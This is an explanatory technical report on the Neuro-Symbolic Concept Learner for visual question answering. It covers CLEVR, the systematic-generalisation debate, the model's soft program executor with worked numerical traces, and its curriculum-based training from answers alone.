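# The Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner: whether separating perception from symbolic reasoning improves systematic generalisation

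## Visual question answering and systematic generalisation

Visual question answering is the task of answering ordinary-language questions about images, such as "What is the colour of the cube right of the red matte object?" A person would find the red matte object, find the cube to its right and name the cube's colour. The Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner (NS-CL; Mao, Gan and colleagues, 2019) follows much the same steps. It uses neural networks to describe the objects in the image and to turn the question into a short program, then uses fixed operations to run the program on the description. This separation of perception from reasoning should, on the face of it, help with pictures and questions that combine familiar things in unfamiliar ways. Researchers disagree about whether it does, and about how much of the benefit an ordinary neural network can get without it.

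In the notation of Mao and colleagues, the program behind the question is:

`Query(colour, Filter(cube, Relate(right, Filter(red matte, Scene))))`

The program runs from the inside out. Suppose the image shows a red matte cylinder with a green cube to its left and a blue cube and a grey sphere to its right. `Scene` returns all four objects. The inner `Filter` keeps the cylinder, `Relate` returns the blue cube and the sphere, the outer `Filter` drops the sphere, and `Query` returns "blue". `Relate` and `Query` each take a single object, so the question only makes sense if the scene has exactly one red matte object and exactly one cube to its right. A domain-specific language (DSL) is a fixed list of operations for building such programs.

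### CLEVR

The question comes from CLEVR, a collection of computer-generated images and questions on which researchers tested most of the models discussed below. Johnson, Li and colleagues (*CLEVR*, 2016) built it because models were scoring well on photographs for the wrong reasons. For example, if people mostly ask "What covers the ground?" about snowy pictures, a model can learn to answer "snow" without using the image. The name refers to Clever Hans, a horse of the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading cues from its observers.

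Each image shows between three and ten objects. An object has four attributes: shape (cube, sphere or cylinder), size (large or small), material (shiny metal or matte rubber) and one of eight colours, which makes 96 possible kinds. The spatial relations between objects are left, right, behind and in front. The software generates a list of objects and positions, then renders the image from it, so the true description of every scene is available. Questions come from 90 "question families", each of which pairs a program template with about four ways of wording it. The software fills in the blanks, runs the program on the object list to get the answer, and rejects any question that has no single answer or that mentions an object needlessly. It also evens out the answers within each family, so that guessing from the wording works poorly. The training set has 70,000 images and 699,989 questions.

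(CLEVR's own operations are slightly finer than those of NS-CL. They filter for red and for matte separately and include an explicit step that checks for a single object, so the opening question takes eight operations there and five in NS-CL.)

A high score on CLEVR means less than it might seem to, because the test questions come from the same 90 families as the training questions, and the test scenes from the same mixture of objects. A model can also reach the right answer by the wrong steps. Johnson and colleagues give the example of "What color is the cube behind the cylinder?", asked of a scene in which both cubes are brown; a model that ignores the cylinder still gets it right. They also warned that a hand-crafted system with explicit knowledge of the CLEVR world might do well on the test and be useless outside it. That warning applies with some force to any model whose reasoning steps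 are CLEVR's own operations. CLEVR nevertheless remains a diagnostic tool. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025), a survey of tests for models that combine images and text, presents it as a probe of compositional reasoning.

### Where the idea of systematicity comes from

A model generalises systematically when it correctly handles new combinations of parts it saw in training. For example, a model that has seen red cylinders and blue cubes should recognise a red cube, and one that understands "the same size as the brown cube" in one kind of question should understand it in another.

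The idea goes back to a 1988 dispute about the human mind. Connectionists proposed to model thought with networks of simple units joined by weighted connections, the forerunners of today's neural networks. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, Fodor and Pylyshyn objected that human abilities are linked in ways that such networks do not explain. For example, nobody understands "John loves the girl" without also understanding "the girl loves John". Someone who had learned English by memorising a phrase book could know one sentence and not the other, since each entry can be learned separately. If sentences consist of parts that can fill different positions, the two abilities go together. Fodor and Pylyshyn applied the same argument to thoughts and concluded that mental representations must have parts too. They extended the claim to creatures without language, arguing that it would be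 very odd to find an animal that could learn to choose the picture with the square larger than the triangle but could never learn the reverse.

Their point is about grammar, not vocabulary. Someone can know the word "cat" without knowing the words "deciduous conifer". Similarly, a model that cannot name purple because it has never seen an example of it has not failed at systematic generalisation.

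*Systematicity redux* sets out the resulting dilemma for connectionism. Either networks cannot explain systematicity, or they explain it by implementing a system of symbols, in which case they are no alternative to one. Chalmers (1993) replied in *Connectionism and compositionality* that the argument, as written, would also rule out networks that implement symbol-processing machines. Everyone agrees that such networks are possible and that they have the structure in question. He traced the mistake to the example network, in which each concept has its own node. Activating the nodes for "John", "loves" and "the girl" does not show who loves whom. In a distributed network, where a concept is a pattern across many units, the pattern for "John" can differ depending on whether John is doing the loving. Chalmers pointed to several working models of this kind, by Smolensky, Elman and Pollack. *On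 being systematically connectionist* (1994) observed that it was generally unclear whether models like these met the challenge.

The reply seems right, but it shows only that a network can have the necessary structure. Chalmers allowed that flexible representations make such structure possible without guaranteeing it. Whether a network acquires it from ordinary training is a question for experiment. *CLOSURE* (Bahdanau, de Vries and colleagues, 2019) made the old idea testable for visual question answering. In this test, a model trains on one set of questions and then answers questions that the training distribution could never have produced, while the words and the rules for combining them stay the same.

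### Three families of model

Purely neural models map an image and a question to an answer without any explicit program. One of the plainest is *FiLM*, in which Perez, Strub and colleagues (2017) use one network to read the question and adjust a second network that processes the image. The image network computes feature maps, grids of numbers that record how strongly some learned pattern is present at each place. For every map *F* in four successive blocks, the question network supplies two numbers, γ and β, and the model replaces *F* by γ*F* + β. A γ of zero switches the map off and a negative one inverts it. The same two numbers apply everywhere in the image, so the model can't use the question to select a location directly. A final classifier picks one of 28 answers. The model also receives grids of image coordinates to help with spatial questions, and it learns the rest from images, questions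 and answers. FiLM has no components that correspond to operations such as "filter" or "relate". Perez and colleagues saw this as an advantage, because a model made of general-purpose parts should be usable in more settings.

MAC is also purely neural but has more structure. Hudson and Manning (2018), in *Compositional Attention Networks for Machine Reasoning*, chained together identical cells, each of which performs one step. A control unit selects words of the question to attend to, a read unit uses them and the current memory to select regions of the image, and a write unit adds the result to the memory. On the opening question, one cell might attend to "red matte object" and the next to "right of". MAC is built to reason in steps and learns what each step should do, again without any programs to learn from. It still doesn't separate perception from reasoning, because every cell reads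 the image features and no step has a fixed meaning.

Neural module networks use explicit programs but learn how to execute them. *Inferring and Executing Programs for Visual Reasoning* (Johnson, Hariharan and colleagues, 2017) introduced the model now known as IEP, in which a trained program generator translates the question into a tree of functions. Each function has its own small network, or module, and the model connects the modules in the shape of the tree. The designers fixed the list of functions, the number of inputs each one takes and a single generic architecture for the modules. A module must learn its function, such as "filter red", from training, and nothing restricts it to that function, because the feature maps passed between modules can carry much other information.

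Mascharka, Tran and colleagues (2018) narrowed that channel in TbD, the model introduced in *Transparency by Design*. They reused the IEP program generator but made the modules that filter and relate pass on only an attention mask, a number between 0 and 1 for each place in the image. They wrote two operations by hand: "and" takes the smaller of two masks' values at each place, and "or" takes the larger. The remaining modules are learned, each with an architecture designed for its job, and they still use the image features, so TbD only partly separates perception from reasoning.

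The third family separates reasoning from perception completely. *Neural-Symbolic VQA* (Yi, Wu and colleagues, 2018) introduced NS-VQA, the predecessor of NS-CL. Its scene parser turns the image into a table that lists each object's shape, size, colour, material and position, and a second network turns the question into a program. Ordinary Python code then runs the program on the table without seeing the image. Both parsers are learned, but the list of attributes and the meaning of every operation are built in. The scene parser learned to recognise the attributes from labelled objects. The question parser started from 270 annotated programs, three for each template, and then trained on questions and answers alone, with a reward whenever its program led to the right answer. NS-CL keeps the three parts but needs neither program annotations nor attribute labels, because it learns its concepts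 and its parser from answers.

| Model | What each operation does | Extra labels for training | Accuracy on CLEVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| FiLM | No separate operations | None | 97.7% |
| MAC | Learned, in unnamed steps | None | 98.9% |
| IEP | Learned | 700,000 programs | 96.9% |
| TbD | Learned, except "and" and "or" | 700,000 programs | 99.1% |
| NS-VQA | Fixed code | 270 programs; labelled objects in 4,000 images | 99.8% |
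| NS-CL | Fixed code applied to learned concepts | Object outlines (boxes) in 4,000 images | 98.9% |

All six models score higher than the 92.6% that the CLEVR team measured for workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The models' scores fall within three percentage points of each other, so the ordinary test barely distinguishes between the designs. The labels also differ considerably from row to row, so an advantage for NS-VQA over FiLM could come as easily from the labelled objects as from separating perception from reasoning.

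### The hypothesis, and three places where it can fail

The hypothesis is that, after the same training, a system that separates perception from reasoning answers questions about new combinations correctly more often than a purely neural model. Mao and colleagues make this claim when they credit NS-CL's separately learned concepts with "enabling combinatorial generalization". The reasoning is that `Filter(cube)` is the same code whether its input is a whole scene or the objects to the right of something red. If the scene description and the program are both correct, the answer will be too, however unusual the combination. This design is more or less Fodor and Pylyshyn's structure of reusable parts, built in by hand.

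Hudson and Manning argued that explicit programs and specialised modules make models rigid, and that this rigidity undermines their ability to generalise. Their objection has some merit, because the argument for separation depends on several conditions. The scene description and the program both come from neural networks, which learned from the same limited examples as other networks. Either can therefore be wrong when the system meets something new.

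The perception module may describe the scene incorrectly. If every red object in training was a cylinder, the network may have learned to treat redness as evidence that an object is a cylinder. It then records a red cube as a cylinder, and `Filter(cube)` discards the object the question was about. The executor cannot correct the error because it has no access to the pixels. CoGenT, a version of CLEVR, tests for this weakness by swapping the colours of cubes and cylinders between training and test. One way to isolate perception errors is to give the executor the true list of objects, which Johnson and colleagues describe as giving a system "perfect sight", because any remaining errors must then have another source.

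The parser is a network that translates a question into a program, and it can produce the wrong program when a familiar phrase appears in an unfamiliar position. Bahdanau and colleagues found that the parsers of both NS-VQA and the module networks lost accuracy on questions that recombined phrases from CLEVR. Some of these failures don't show up in the final score, because when the steps of a program do not fit together, NS-VQA picks one of the possible answers at random, which will be right half the time on a yes-or-no question.

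Execution can give a wrong answer even when the description and the program are both right. Learned modules carry this risk. When Bahdanau and colleagues supplied the correct programs for their new questions, the modules of IEP often still failed. Fixed code removes this risk because an operation does the same thing in every program, but the system is still limited to the operations it has. "What colour is the third object from the left?" uses only simple words, but NS-CL has no operation that puts objects in order, so it cannot express the question as a program, and further training with the same operations will not change that.

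## How the Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner answers a question

NS-CL brings the image and the question together only in the executor, which runs the program. The executor scores each object against the concepts in the program and combines the scores by fixed rules. Mao and colleagues call this execution "quasi-symbolic" because it follows the rules of an ordinary program but passes probabilities between steps.

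### From the image to a list of objects

Mask R-CNN, a pretrained object detector, draws a box around each object it finds. ResNet-34, a general-purpose 34-layer image network, then computes feature maps of the image. For each box, NS-CL crops the feature maps to the box, rescales the crop to a fixed size and joins it to features of the whole image. The result is a vector (a list of numbers), written *o*ᵢ for object *i*, that encodes how the object looks.

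The model needs the features of the whole image because some properties are relative. After cropping and rescaling, a small cube looks much like a large one, and the crop doesn't show where the object is in the scene.

If the detector, Mask R-CNN, misses an object, later steps cannot add it and must work on a scene without it. This happened in a test on images from the game Minecraft, where the detector failed to find a pig behind a tree.

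At this stage, NS-VQA has a table with entries such as "small, grey, metal, cube", whereas NS-CL has only unlabelled numbers that mix the object's colour, shape and material with some information about its surroundings. Any separation between colour and shape has to happen in the next step.

### Concepts as vectors

In NS-CL an attribute is a small neural network and a concept is a vector. The network for colour, *u*_colour, maps an object's vector into a "colour space", and the network for shape maps the same vector into a different space. Red, blue and the other colours each have a learned vector in the colour space. To decide whether an object is red, NS-CL measures how closely the object's position in colour space lines up with the vector for red:

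`Pr[object i is red] = σ( (cos(u_colour(o_i), v_red) − γ) / τ )`

Here cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The sigmoid function, σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)), turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The constant γ is the similarity at which the probability is one half, and τ sets how sharply the probability changes around that point. For example, with γ = 0.5 and τ = 0.1 (invented values), a similarity of 0.8 gives a probability of σ(3), or about 0.95, and a similarity of 0.2 gives σ(−3), or about 0.05.

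This is a simplified version. The full formula adds up the comparison over all attributes, with a weight for each:

`Pr[object i is red] = σ( Σ_a b_a · (cos(u_a(o_i), v_red) − γ) / τ )`

The weights *b* add up to 1 and show which attribute the concept belongs to. If red has a weight of 1 on colour and 0 elsewhere, the formula reduces to the simpler one. Mao and colleagues define *b* only as a normalised vector that comes with each concept. *Neuro-Symbolic VQA*, Berlot-Attwell's (2021) review of such models, describes it as a constant that the designer must supply. On that reading, NS-CL starts with the information that red and blue are alternatives to each other and that red and cube are not, which a child learning the words would have to work out.

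Relations use the same recipe on pairs. The model joins the vectors of two objects, maps the pair into a space for relations and compares it with the vector for the relation:

`Pr[i is left of j] = σ( (cos(u_rel(o_i, o_j), v_left) − γ) / τ )`

For a scene with *n* objects this gives a table of *n* × *n* scores. "The same colour as" needs no concept vector, since the model can compare the two objects directly:

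`Pr[i has the same colour as j] = σ( (cos(u_colour(o_i), u_colour(o_j)) − γ) / τ )`

The formula doesn't mention any particular colour, so two objects could match in a colour for which the model has no word.

Mao, Tenenbaum and Wu (2025), in *Building Intelligent Agents with Neuro-Symbolic Concepts*, restate the idea in a way that shows why it might help with new combinations. They write a concept as a triple of parameters, a program and neural components. For "orange", the parameter is an object *x*, the program is `filter(x, ORANGE)` and the neural component is a learned vector, ORANGE. Every colour word uses the same program and differs only in its vector, so "orange cylinder" needs only the parts for "orange" and "cylinder".

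This is true of the program, but perception can still confuse colour with shape. The colour network receives the whole object vector, including information about shape, and can use any of it. Separate spaces allow colour and shape to be independent, but whether they are depends on what the networks learned.

### From the question to a program

Hand-written rules prepare the question before any network processes it. They find the words that name concepts and replace them with placeholders that show only what type of concept each one is. They also treat a run of neighbouring concept words as a single unit, so "red matte object" gets one placeholder. The opening question becomes:

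`What is the ATTRIBUTE-1 of the CONCEPT-1 RELATION-1 of the CONCEPT-2?`

A vector then represents each word, with 256 numbers for the word and 128 for its position. Words for colours, shapes, sizes and materials all share the same 256 numbers, so the parser's input is identical whether the question mentions red or purple. A parser that handles a question about red objects therefore handles the same question about purple ones, even if purple never occurred in training.

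That is systematic generalisation, but its source is the rules rather than the separation of perception from reasoning. A purely neural model could use the same placeholders. The rules also require a list of concept words with their types, which is available for CLEVR. For ordinary language, Mao and colleagues suggest finding such words with software that labels parts of speech, and they leave automatic discovery to future work.

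The parser is an encoder followed by a decoder. The encoder is a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a network that processes a sequence word by word and updates a running summary. It has two layers and processes the question in both directions. Its final summary, *f*₀, is a vector that represents the whole question.

The decoder builds the program from the outside in. Given a summary *f*, it does the following:

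1. It chooses an operation, such as `Query` or `Filter`.
2. If the operation needs a concept, it chooses one from those in the question.
3. For each remaining input of the operation, it computes a new summary from *f* and the chosen operation, and starts again at step 1 with that summary.

A branch ends when the decoder chooses `Scene`, which has no inputs. For the opening question, the decoder makes these choices:

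| Summary | Operation | Concept |
|---|---|---|
| *f*₀ | `Query` | colour |
| *f*₁ | `Filter` | cube |
| *f*₂ | `Relate` | right |
| *f*₃ | `Filter` | red matte object |
| *f*₄ | `Scene` | none |

The program never branches more than two ways at once, because no operation takes more than two inputs of this kind. A question that identifies an object by two relations, such as being right of the sphere and also left of the cube, needs two branches, because `Intersection` combines two sets of objects. The decoder computes a separate summary for each branch, using different networks for the left and right inputs, and builds the branches independently.

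This procedure can in principle produce programs of any size, but because every choice is learned, it can still misparse a familiar phrase in a new position. The decoder chooses operations from summaries that are all derived from *f*₀, whereas NS-VQA's parser attends to the individual words at each step.

The parser is almost perfect on ordinary CLEVR questions. Mao and colleagues ran its programs on the true scene descriptions, which removes perception errors, and found that more than 99.9% gave the right answer, counting invalid and ambiguous programs as wrong. But these questions come from the same templates as the training questions, so the result is no evidence of how well the parser handles new question structures.

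### The operations

The DSL has thirteen operations. Each takes and returns values of fixed types, which determine how the operations can be combined. An *object set* may contain any number of objects, while the *object* type holds exactly one. `Count` returns an integer, so its result cannot be used as input to `Filter`, which expects an object set.

| Operation | Takes | Returns | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
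| `Scene` | nothing | object set | All objects |
| `Filter` | object set, concept | object set | Those that have the concept |
| `Relate` | object, relation | object set | Those that stand in the relation to the object |
| `AERelate` | object, attribute | object set | Those with the same colour, shape, etc. as the object |
| `Intersection` | two object sets | object set | Objects in both |
| `Union` | two object sets | object set | Objects in either |
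| `Query` | object, attribute | concept | The object's colour, shape, etc. |
| `AEQuery` | two objects, attribute | yes or no | Whether they share the same colour, shape, etc. |
| `Exist` | object set | yes or no | Whether the set has any members |
| `Count` | object set | integer | How many members it has |
| `CLessThan` | two object sets | yes or no | Whether the first has fewer members |
| `CGreaterThan` | two object sets | yes or no | Whether the first has more members |
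| `CEqual` | two object sets | yes or no | Whether they have equally many members |

("AE" stands for attribute equality, and the "C" in the last three stands for counting.)

NS-CL represents a set of objects as a *soft mask*, which gives each object in the scene a probability from 0 to 1 of belonging to the set. In an ordinary program, an object would either belong to the set or not. `Scene` returns a mask in which every probability is 1.

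`Filter` compares the incoming mask with the concept scores and keeps the smaller number for each object:

`Filter: out_i = min(in_i, Pr[i has the concept])`

`Intersection` also takes the minimum, and `Union` takes the maximum. These rules come from Gödel logic, one of several ways of extending "and" and "or" from true and false to degrees in between. Another way is to multiply the probabilities. Mao, Shi and colleagues (2022) switched to this when they reused the executor for a later model in *Grammar-Based Grounded Lexicon Learning*, because it suited their method of averaging over many candidate programs.

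Multiplying the scores gives somewhat different results from taking the minimum. In the paper's example, "How many shiny cubes are there?", three objects have cube scores of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.9 and shininess scores of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9. The products are 0.08, 0.08 and 0.81, which add up to 0.97. The minimums are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, which add up to 1.1. Both totals round to 1. The gap widens with more conditions, since five scores of 0.9 have a product of 0.59 but a minimum of 0.9.

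`Relate`, `Query` and a few other operations need a single object, so the executor must convert a set into one. It does this with the formula:

`Object = softmax( log( p_i / (1 − p_i) ) )`

The softmax function raises e to the power of each number and divides each result by their sum. The exponential undoes the logarithm, so the formula divides each object's odds, *p*ᵢ/(1 − *p*ᵢ), by the sum of all the objects' odds. The results add up to 1, and each is the probability that the object is the one being referred to.

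`Relate` then takes an average of the relation scores, weighted by these probabilities:

`Relate: out_i = Σ_j in_j · Pr[i stands in the relation to j]`

If the executor puts all the weight for "the red sphere" on one object, this copies that object's row of the relation table. If it splits the weight between two objects, this mixes their rows. `AERelate` works the same way with the scores for "same colour as".

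`Query` first makes the scores within an attribute compete. Up to this point each score stands alone, and an object could be 0.9 red and 0.9 blue at the same time. For each object, `Query` divides the score for each colour by the sum of that object's colour scores, and then averages over the objects:

`Query: Pr[answer = c] = Σ_i in_i · score_i(c) / Σ_c' score_i(c')`

where *c*′ runs over all the concepts of the attribute. `Exist` returns the largest number in the mask, and `Count` returns the sum. Comparisons of numbers apply a sigmoid to the difference between two such sums, *n*₁ and *n*₂:

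`CLessThan: σ( (n₂ − n₁ − 1 + γ_c) / τ_c )`

`CEqual: σ( (γ_c − |n₁ − n₂|) / (γ_c · τ_c) )`

`CGreaterThan` is `CLessThan` with the two sums swapped. Mao and colleagues used γ_c = 0.5 and τ_c = 0.25. With these values, the probability of "equal" is 0.98 when the two counts are the same and 0.02 when they differ by one.

None of these formulas depends on the number of objects, and Mao, Tenenbaum and Wu say that explicit reasoning about sets makes the system robust to that number. This is right for most of the operations, but not for `Count` when the masks are soft, because small scores add up across objects. In a scene with ten objects, none of them red, a leftover score of 0.05 for each gives a count of 0.5 red objects.

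### A question worked through

Suppose the scene contains a red sphere (object 1), a blue cube (object 2) and a green cylinder (object 3), and the question is "What is the colour of the cube right of the red sphere?" The program is:

`Query(colour, Filter(cube, Relate(right, Filter(red sphere, Scene))))`

In this invented example, three objects score 0.95, 0.03 and 0.04 for red and 0.98, 0.06 and 0.10 for sphere. Taking the smaller score for each object gives the mask (0.95, 0.03, 0.04) for "red sphere".

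`Relate` needs a single object, so the executor converts the mask into probabilities over the objects. The odds are 0.95/0.05 = 19 for object 1, about 0.03 for object 2 and about 0.04 for object 3. Dividing each by the total gives (0.996, 0.002, 0.002), so a strong preference for object 1 becomes near certainty.

The relation scores for "right of" are:

| Reference object | Object 1 is right of it | Object 2 is right of it | Object 3 is right of it |
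|---|---|---|---|
| Object 1 | 0.02 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Object 2 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.90 |
| Object 3 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

For object 2, the weighted sum is 0.996 × 0.97 + 0.002 × 0.02 + 0.002 × 0.08, or about 0.97. The same calculation gives 0.02 for object 1 and 0.94 for object 3, so the cylinder and the cube are both to the right of the sphere. The cube scores are 0.04, 0.96 and 0.05, so `Filter(cube)` keeps object 2 and drops object 3.

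The complete trace is:

| Step | Object 1 (red sphere) | Object 2 (blue cube) | Object 3 (green cylinder) |
|---|---|---|---|
| `Scene` | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| `Filter(red sphere)` | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Convert to one object | 0.996 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| `Relate(right)` | 0.02 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| `Filter(cube)` | 0.02 | 0.96 | 0.05 |
| Convert to one object | 0.001 | 0.997 | 0.002 |

For `Query`, let object 2 score 0.95 for blue, 0.03 for red and 0.01 for each of the other six colours. The scores add up to 1.04, so blue gets 0.95/1.04, or 0.91. The other two objects have almost no weight, so the answer is "blue" with a probability of 0.91.

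The same mask would also work for other questions. The program for "Is there a cube right of the red sphere?" ends in `Exist`, which returns 0.96, and the program for "How many cubes are right of the red sphere?" ends in `Count`, which returns 1.03.

### One wrong score

Now suppose that perception mistakes the blue cube for a cylinder, and its cube score falls from 0.96 to 0.04. Nothing changes up to and including `Relate(right)`. After that the trace is different:

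| Step | Object 1 (red sphere) | Object 2 (blue cube) | Object 3 (green cylinder) |
|---|---|---|---|
| `Relate(right)` | 0.02 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| `Filter(cube)` | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Convert to one object | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.46 |

The answer is now "green", the colour of the cylinder, with a probability of 0.42, ahead of "blue" with 0.34 and "red" with 0.19. Object 3 scores 0.95 for green, 0.04 for red and 0.01 for the rest; object 1 scores 0.95 for red and 0.01 for the rest.

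The trace shows that two objects are to the right of the sphere and neither is classified as a cube, so either the question or a cube score is wrong. FiLM might make the same mistake on the same picture, but it has no step at which one could find it.

The last row also shows a weakness of soft execution. After `Filter(cube)`, every number in the mask is 0.05 or less, which should mean that no such cube exists. But the conversion compares the objects only with each other, so it produces a candidate anyway. There is also a problem when two objects both fit. If each has a score of 0.95, the conversion gives each about one half, and `Query` blends their colours.

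The executor therefore has to check the mask before converting it. Mao and colleagues built in such checks and give an example of each problem. For "What is the color of the big box left of the blue metal cylinder?", the program stopped at its first `Filter` with the message "No such object found!" The scene did contain the cylinder, but its scores showed that the perception module had misclassified its material as rubber. For "What is the color of the big metal object?", asked about a scene with more than one such object, the program stopped with "Ambiguous Referral!"

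These checks are an advantage over a model like FiLM, which always gives an answer, but they catch only errors that leave a set with too few or too many members. If perception had mistaken the green cylinder for the cube and the cube for a cylinder, the program would have found exactly one "cube" and answered "green" without reporting an error. NS-CL can also make an error and still answer correctly, as it did on one photograph where it located a dish instead of the cake the question was about.

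Berlot-Attwell says the fixed operations make the model's reasoning perfectly traceable and give some awareness of its limits, but also prevent the model from extending its reasoning. The only learned parts of the executor are the concept vectors and the networks that map objects into the attribute and relation spaces.

### Why the steps are soft

NS-CL uses soft masks rather than a table of plain facts like NS-VQA's, even though the masks can make counts less exact and introduce false candidates. It has no labelled objects to learn from, so it has to improve its concept scores using only the correct answers to questions.

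Neural networks learn by gradient descent. This method calculates how the error would change if each number in the network were slightly larger or smaller, then adjusts every number in the direction that reduces the error. It requires the answer to respond smoothly to small changes. In the faulty example, raising the blue cube's cube score from 0.04 to 0.10 raises the probability of "blue" from 0.34 to 0.55, so gradient descent can push the score up. With yes-or-no facts, the object wouldn't count as a cube at either score. The answer would stay the same, and gradient descent would have no basis for raising the score.

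Every operation in the executor is differentiable, meaning that the method can calculate its slope, so the correction runs from the answer back through `Query`, `Filter` and `Relate` to the concept vectors, the attribute networks and ResNet-34. It doesn't reach the parser this way because the parser makes an all-or-nothing choice between operations, so NS-CL trains the parser by reinforcement learning.

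A correction of this kind can also alter a classification that was already right. In the faulty example, the answer "blue" would become more likely if the blue cube counted as a cube, but also if the green cylinder counted as blue. Gradient descent pushes the model towards both changes at once, and other questions about other scenes are needed to undo the second.

*Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators* (2020) explains that a minimum, such as the one in `Filter`, passes the whole correction to the smaller of its two inputs. In the faulty example, the cube score of 0.04 is below the relation score of 0.97, so the correction goes to the score that is wrong. In the original example, the two scores were 0.96 and 0.97. The cube score again receives the whole correction and "right of" receives none from that object, although a tiny change in the scores would have reversed this.

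The correction keeps its size through a long series of minimums, where products would shrink it, but learning can get stuck. In a small test, the same analysis used minimum and maximum to satisfy the formula "(*a* or *b*) and (not-*a* or *c*)", and gradient descent reached a best solution from only 88.8% of random starting points. That result may overstate the risk for NS-CL. Gradient descent gets stuck there because *a* appears both plainly and negated, so different parts of the formula push its value in opposite directions, and NS-CL's DSL has no "not" operation.

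### Discrete execution at test time

The operations need to be smooth only during training. Mao and colleagues note that they can all be made discrete afterwards, as in NS-VQA. Each score then becomes a yes or a no, a mask becomes a list of objects, `Count` becomes the length of the list, and the conversion to a single object becomes a check that the list has exactly one entry.

Yi and colleagues give a trace of this kind for a question that asks what a grey ball is made of and picks out the ball by its size, which matches the cylinder's. The scene has six objects, and the steps return:

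| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| All objects | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 |
| Keep the cylinders | 3 |
| Check that there is only one | 3 |
| Find objects of the same size | 1, 4 |
| Keep the grey ones | 1 |
| Keep the spheres | 1 |
| Check that there is only one | 1 |
| Look up its material | rubber |

The fourth step excludes the cylinder itself, as the question requires. NS-CL's soft formula for `AERelate` would include it, because any vector has a cosine similarity of 1 with itself. An implementation therefore has to remove the reference object separately.

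Discrete execution solves the counting problem, because ten scores of 0.05 become ten zeros. In the faulty example, no object passes `Filter(cube)` with a cut-off of 0.5, so the executor returns no answer instead of a wrong one. But discrete execution also discards how close each decision was, so a cube with a score of 0.49 is excluded just like one with a score of 0.01.

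## How it learns concepts and question meaning from answers alone

A training example for NS-CL is an image, a question and the correct answer. It doesn't show which object is red or which operations the question requires. The model has to learn both concepts and parsing from whether its answers are right, and each is hard to learn without the other. If the parser produces the wrong program, changing the concept scores to fit the right answer makes them worse. The right program also looks like a mistake when wrong concept scores lead it to a wrong answer.

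### What training maximises

The parser gives every program it could produce a probability, which is the product of the probabilities of the choices that build it. Mao and colleagues train the model to maximise the expected probability of the right answer over all these programs:

`Σ_P Pr[P | question; Θ_s] · Pr[right answer | P, image; Θ_v]`

Here Θ_s stands for the adjustable numbers in the parser, and Θ_v for those in ResNet-34, the attribute networks and the concept vectors.

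The answer to the earlier question about the colour of the cube right of the red sphere is "blue". Suppose the parser gives the correct program a probability of 0.8 and gives 0.2 to `Query(colour, Filter(red sphere, Scene))`, which returns the sphere's colour. The first program answers "blue" with a probability of 0.91 and the second with about 0.01, so the expected probability of "blue" is 0.8 × 0.91 + 0.2 × 0.01, or 0.73. Training can raise this figure by increasing the executor's confidence in "blue" or by moving probability to the correct program.

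The first of these is ordinary gradient descent, which is possible because the executor is differentiable. Li, Huang and colleagues (2020) rebuilt the model in *A Competence-aware Curriculum for Visual Concepts Learning via Question Answering*. They sample one program from the parser, run it, and adjust the concept vectors to raise the log probability of the right answer.

For the parser's all-or-nothing choices, NS-CL uses REINFORCE, a standard algorithm for learning from rewards. The reward *r* is 1 if a program's answer is right and 0 otherwise. The slope of the expected reward with respect to the parser's numbers is:

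`∇ Σ_P Pr[P] · r(P) = Σ_P r(P) · ∇Pr[P] = Σ_P Pr[P] · r(P) · ∇log Pr[P]`

The last step holds because the slope of log Pr[*P*] is the slope of Pr[*P*] divided by Pr[*P*]. The result is an average over programs drawn from the parser, so NS-CL can estimate it by drawing a few programs, running them and making the successful ones more probable. The reward is used only as a number, so NS-CL doesn't have to differentiate through the choice of operation.

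The estimate is noisy because most programs fail early in training and change nothing, and a wrong program still gets a yes-or-no question right about half the time. Li and colleagues reduce the noise by subtracting a running average of past rewards, so a program becomes more probable only if it does better than usual.

A parser trained this way depends heavily on its starting point. NS-VQA also used REINFORCE, after some training on annotated programs. Yi and colleagues report 99.8% accuracy with three annotated programs per CLEVR question family, 89.5% with two and 74.4% with one. NS-CL has no annotated programs to start from, so it depends on the order of its training questions.

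### The curriculum

Training on easy examples before hard ones is known as curriculum learning. Mao and colleagues sort questions by the depth of their programs, which is the number of operations on the longest path down to `Scene`. "What is the shape of the red object?" has a depth of 3, the report's opening question has a depth of 5, and the deepest CLEVR questions reach 9. Training goes through four stages:

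| Stage | Questions | Main thing to learn | Parts held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Depth 3, about single objects or pairs | Colours, shapes, sizes and materials | None |
| 2 | Depth below 5, with relations | "Left of", "behind" and so on | Attribute networks and the concept vectors for objects |
| 3 | All CLEVR questions | Parsing complex questions | All of perception |
| 4 | All CLEVR questions | Fine adjustment | None |

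Over the same period the scenes grow from three objects to ten.

The first stage can start learning before the parser or the concept vectors mean anything. Suppose the question is "What is the colour of the cube?" and the answer is "red". A program that ends in `Count` returns a number and can never earn a reward here, so the parser gets some guidance before perception has learned anything. When the parser tries `Query(colour, Filter(cube, Scene))`, the meaningless cube scores spread the weight over all the objects, and the correction makes every one of them count as slightly more red. Scenes with this answer always contain an object that looks red, while the other colours vary from scene to scene, so over many scenes the corrections add up only for the red-looking objects.

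This also suggests why the number of objects matters. When the model can't identify the cube, the red object gets about a third of the correction in a scene with three objects and about a tenth in a scene with ten. The rest goes to the other objects as noise.

Mao and colleagues tried removing each part of the curriculum. When scenes of every size were included from the start, perception accuracy stayed near chance, even on first-stage questions. The joint training of perception and parser did not converge when questions of every depth were introduced at once.

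Li and colleagues, a separate group, found a similar but weaker effect. With questions in random order, their rebuilt model was still only 44.7% accurate after 700,000 training samples. That is barely better than always giving the most common answer for each type of question, which scores 42.1% according to Hudson and Manning. The model eventually converged after about 1.2 million samples, compared with about 800,000 for the fixed curriculum. However, Li and colleagues had first trained their parser on 1,000 questions with correct programs, so their experiment doesn't show that NS-CL could learn from answers alone without a curriculum.

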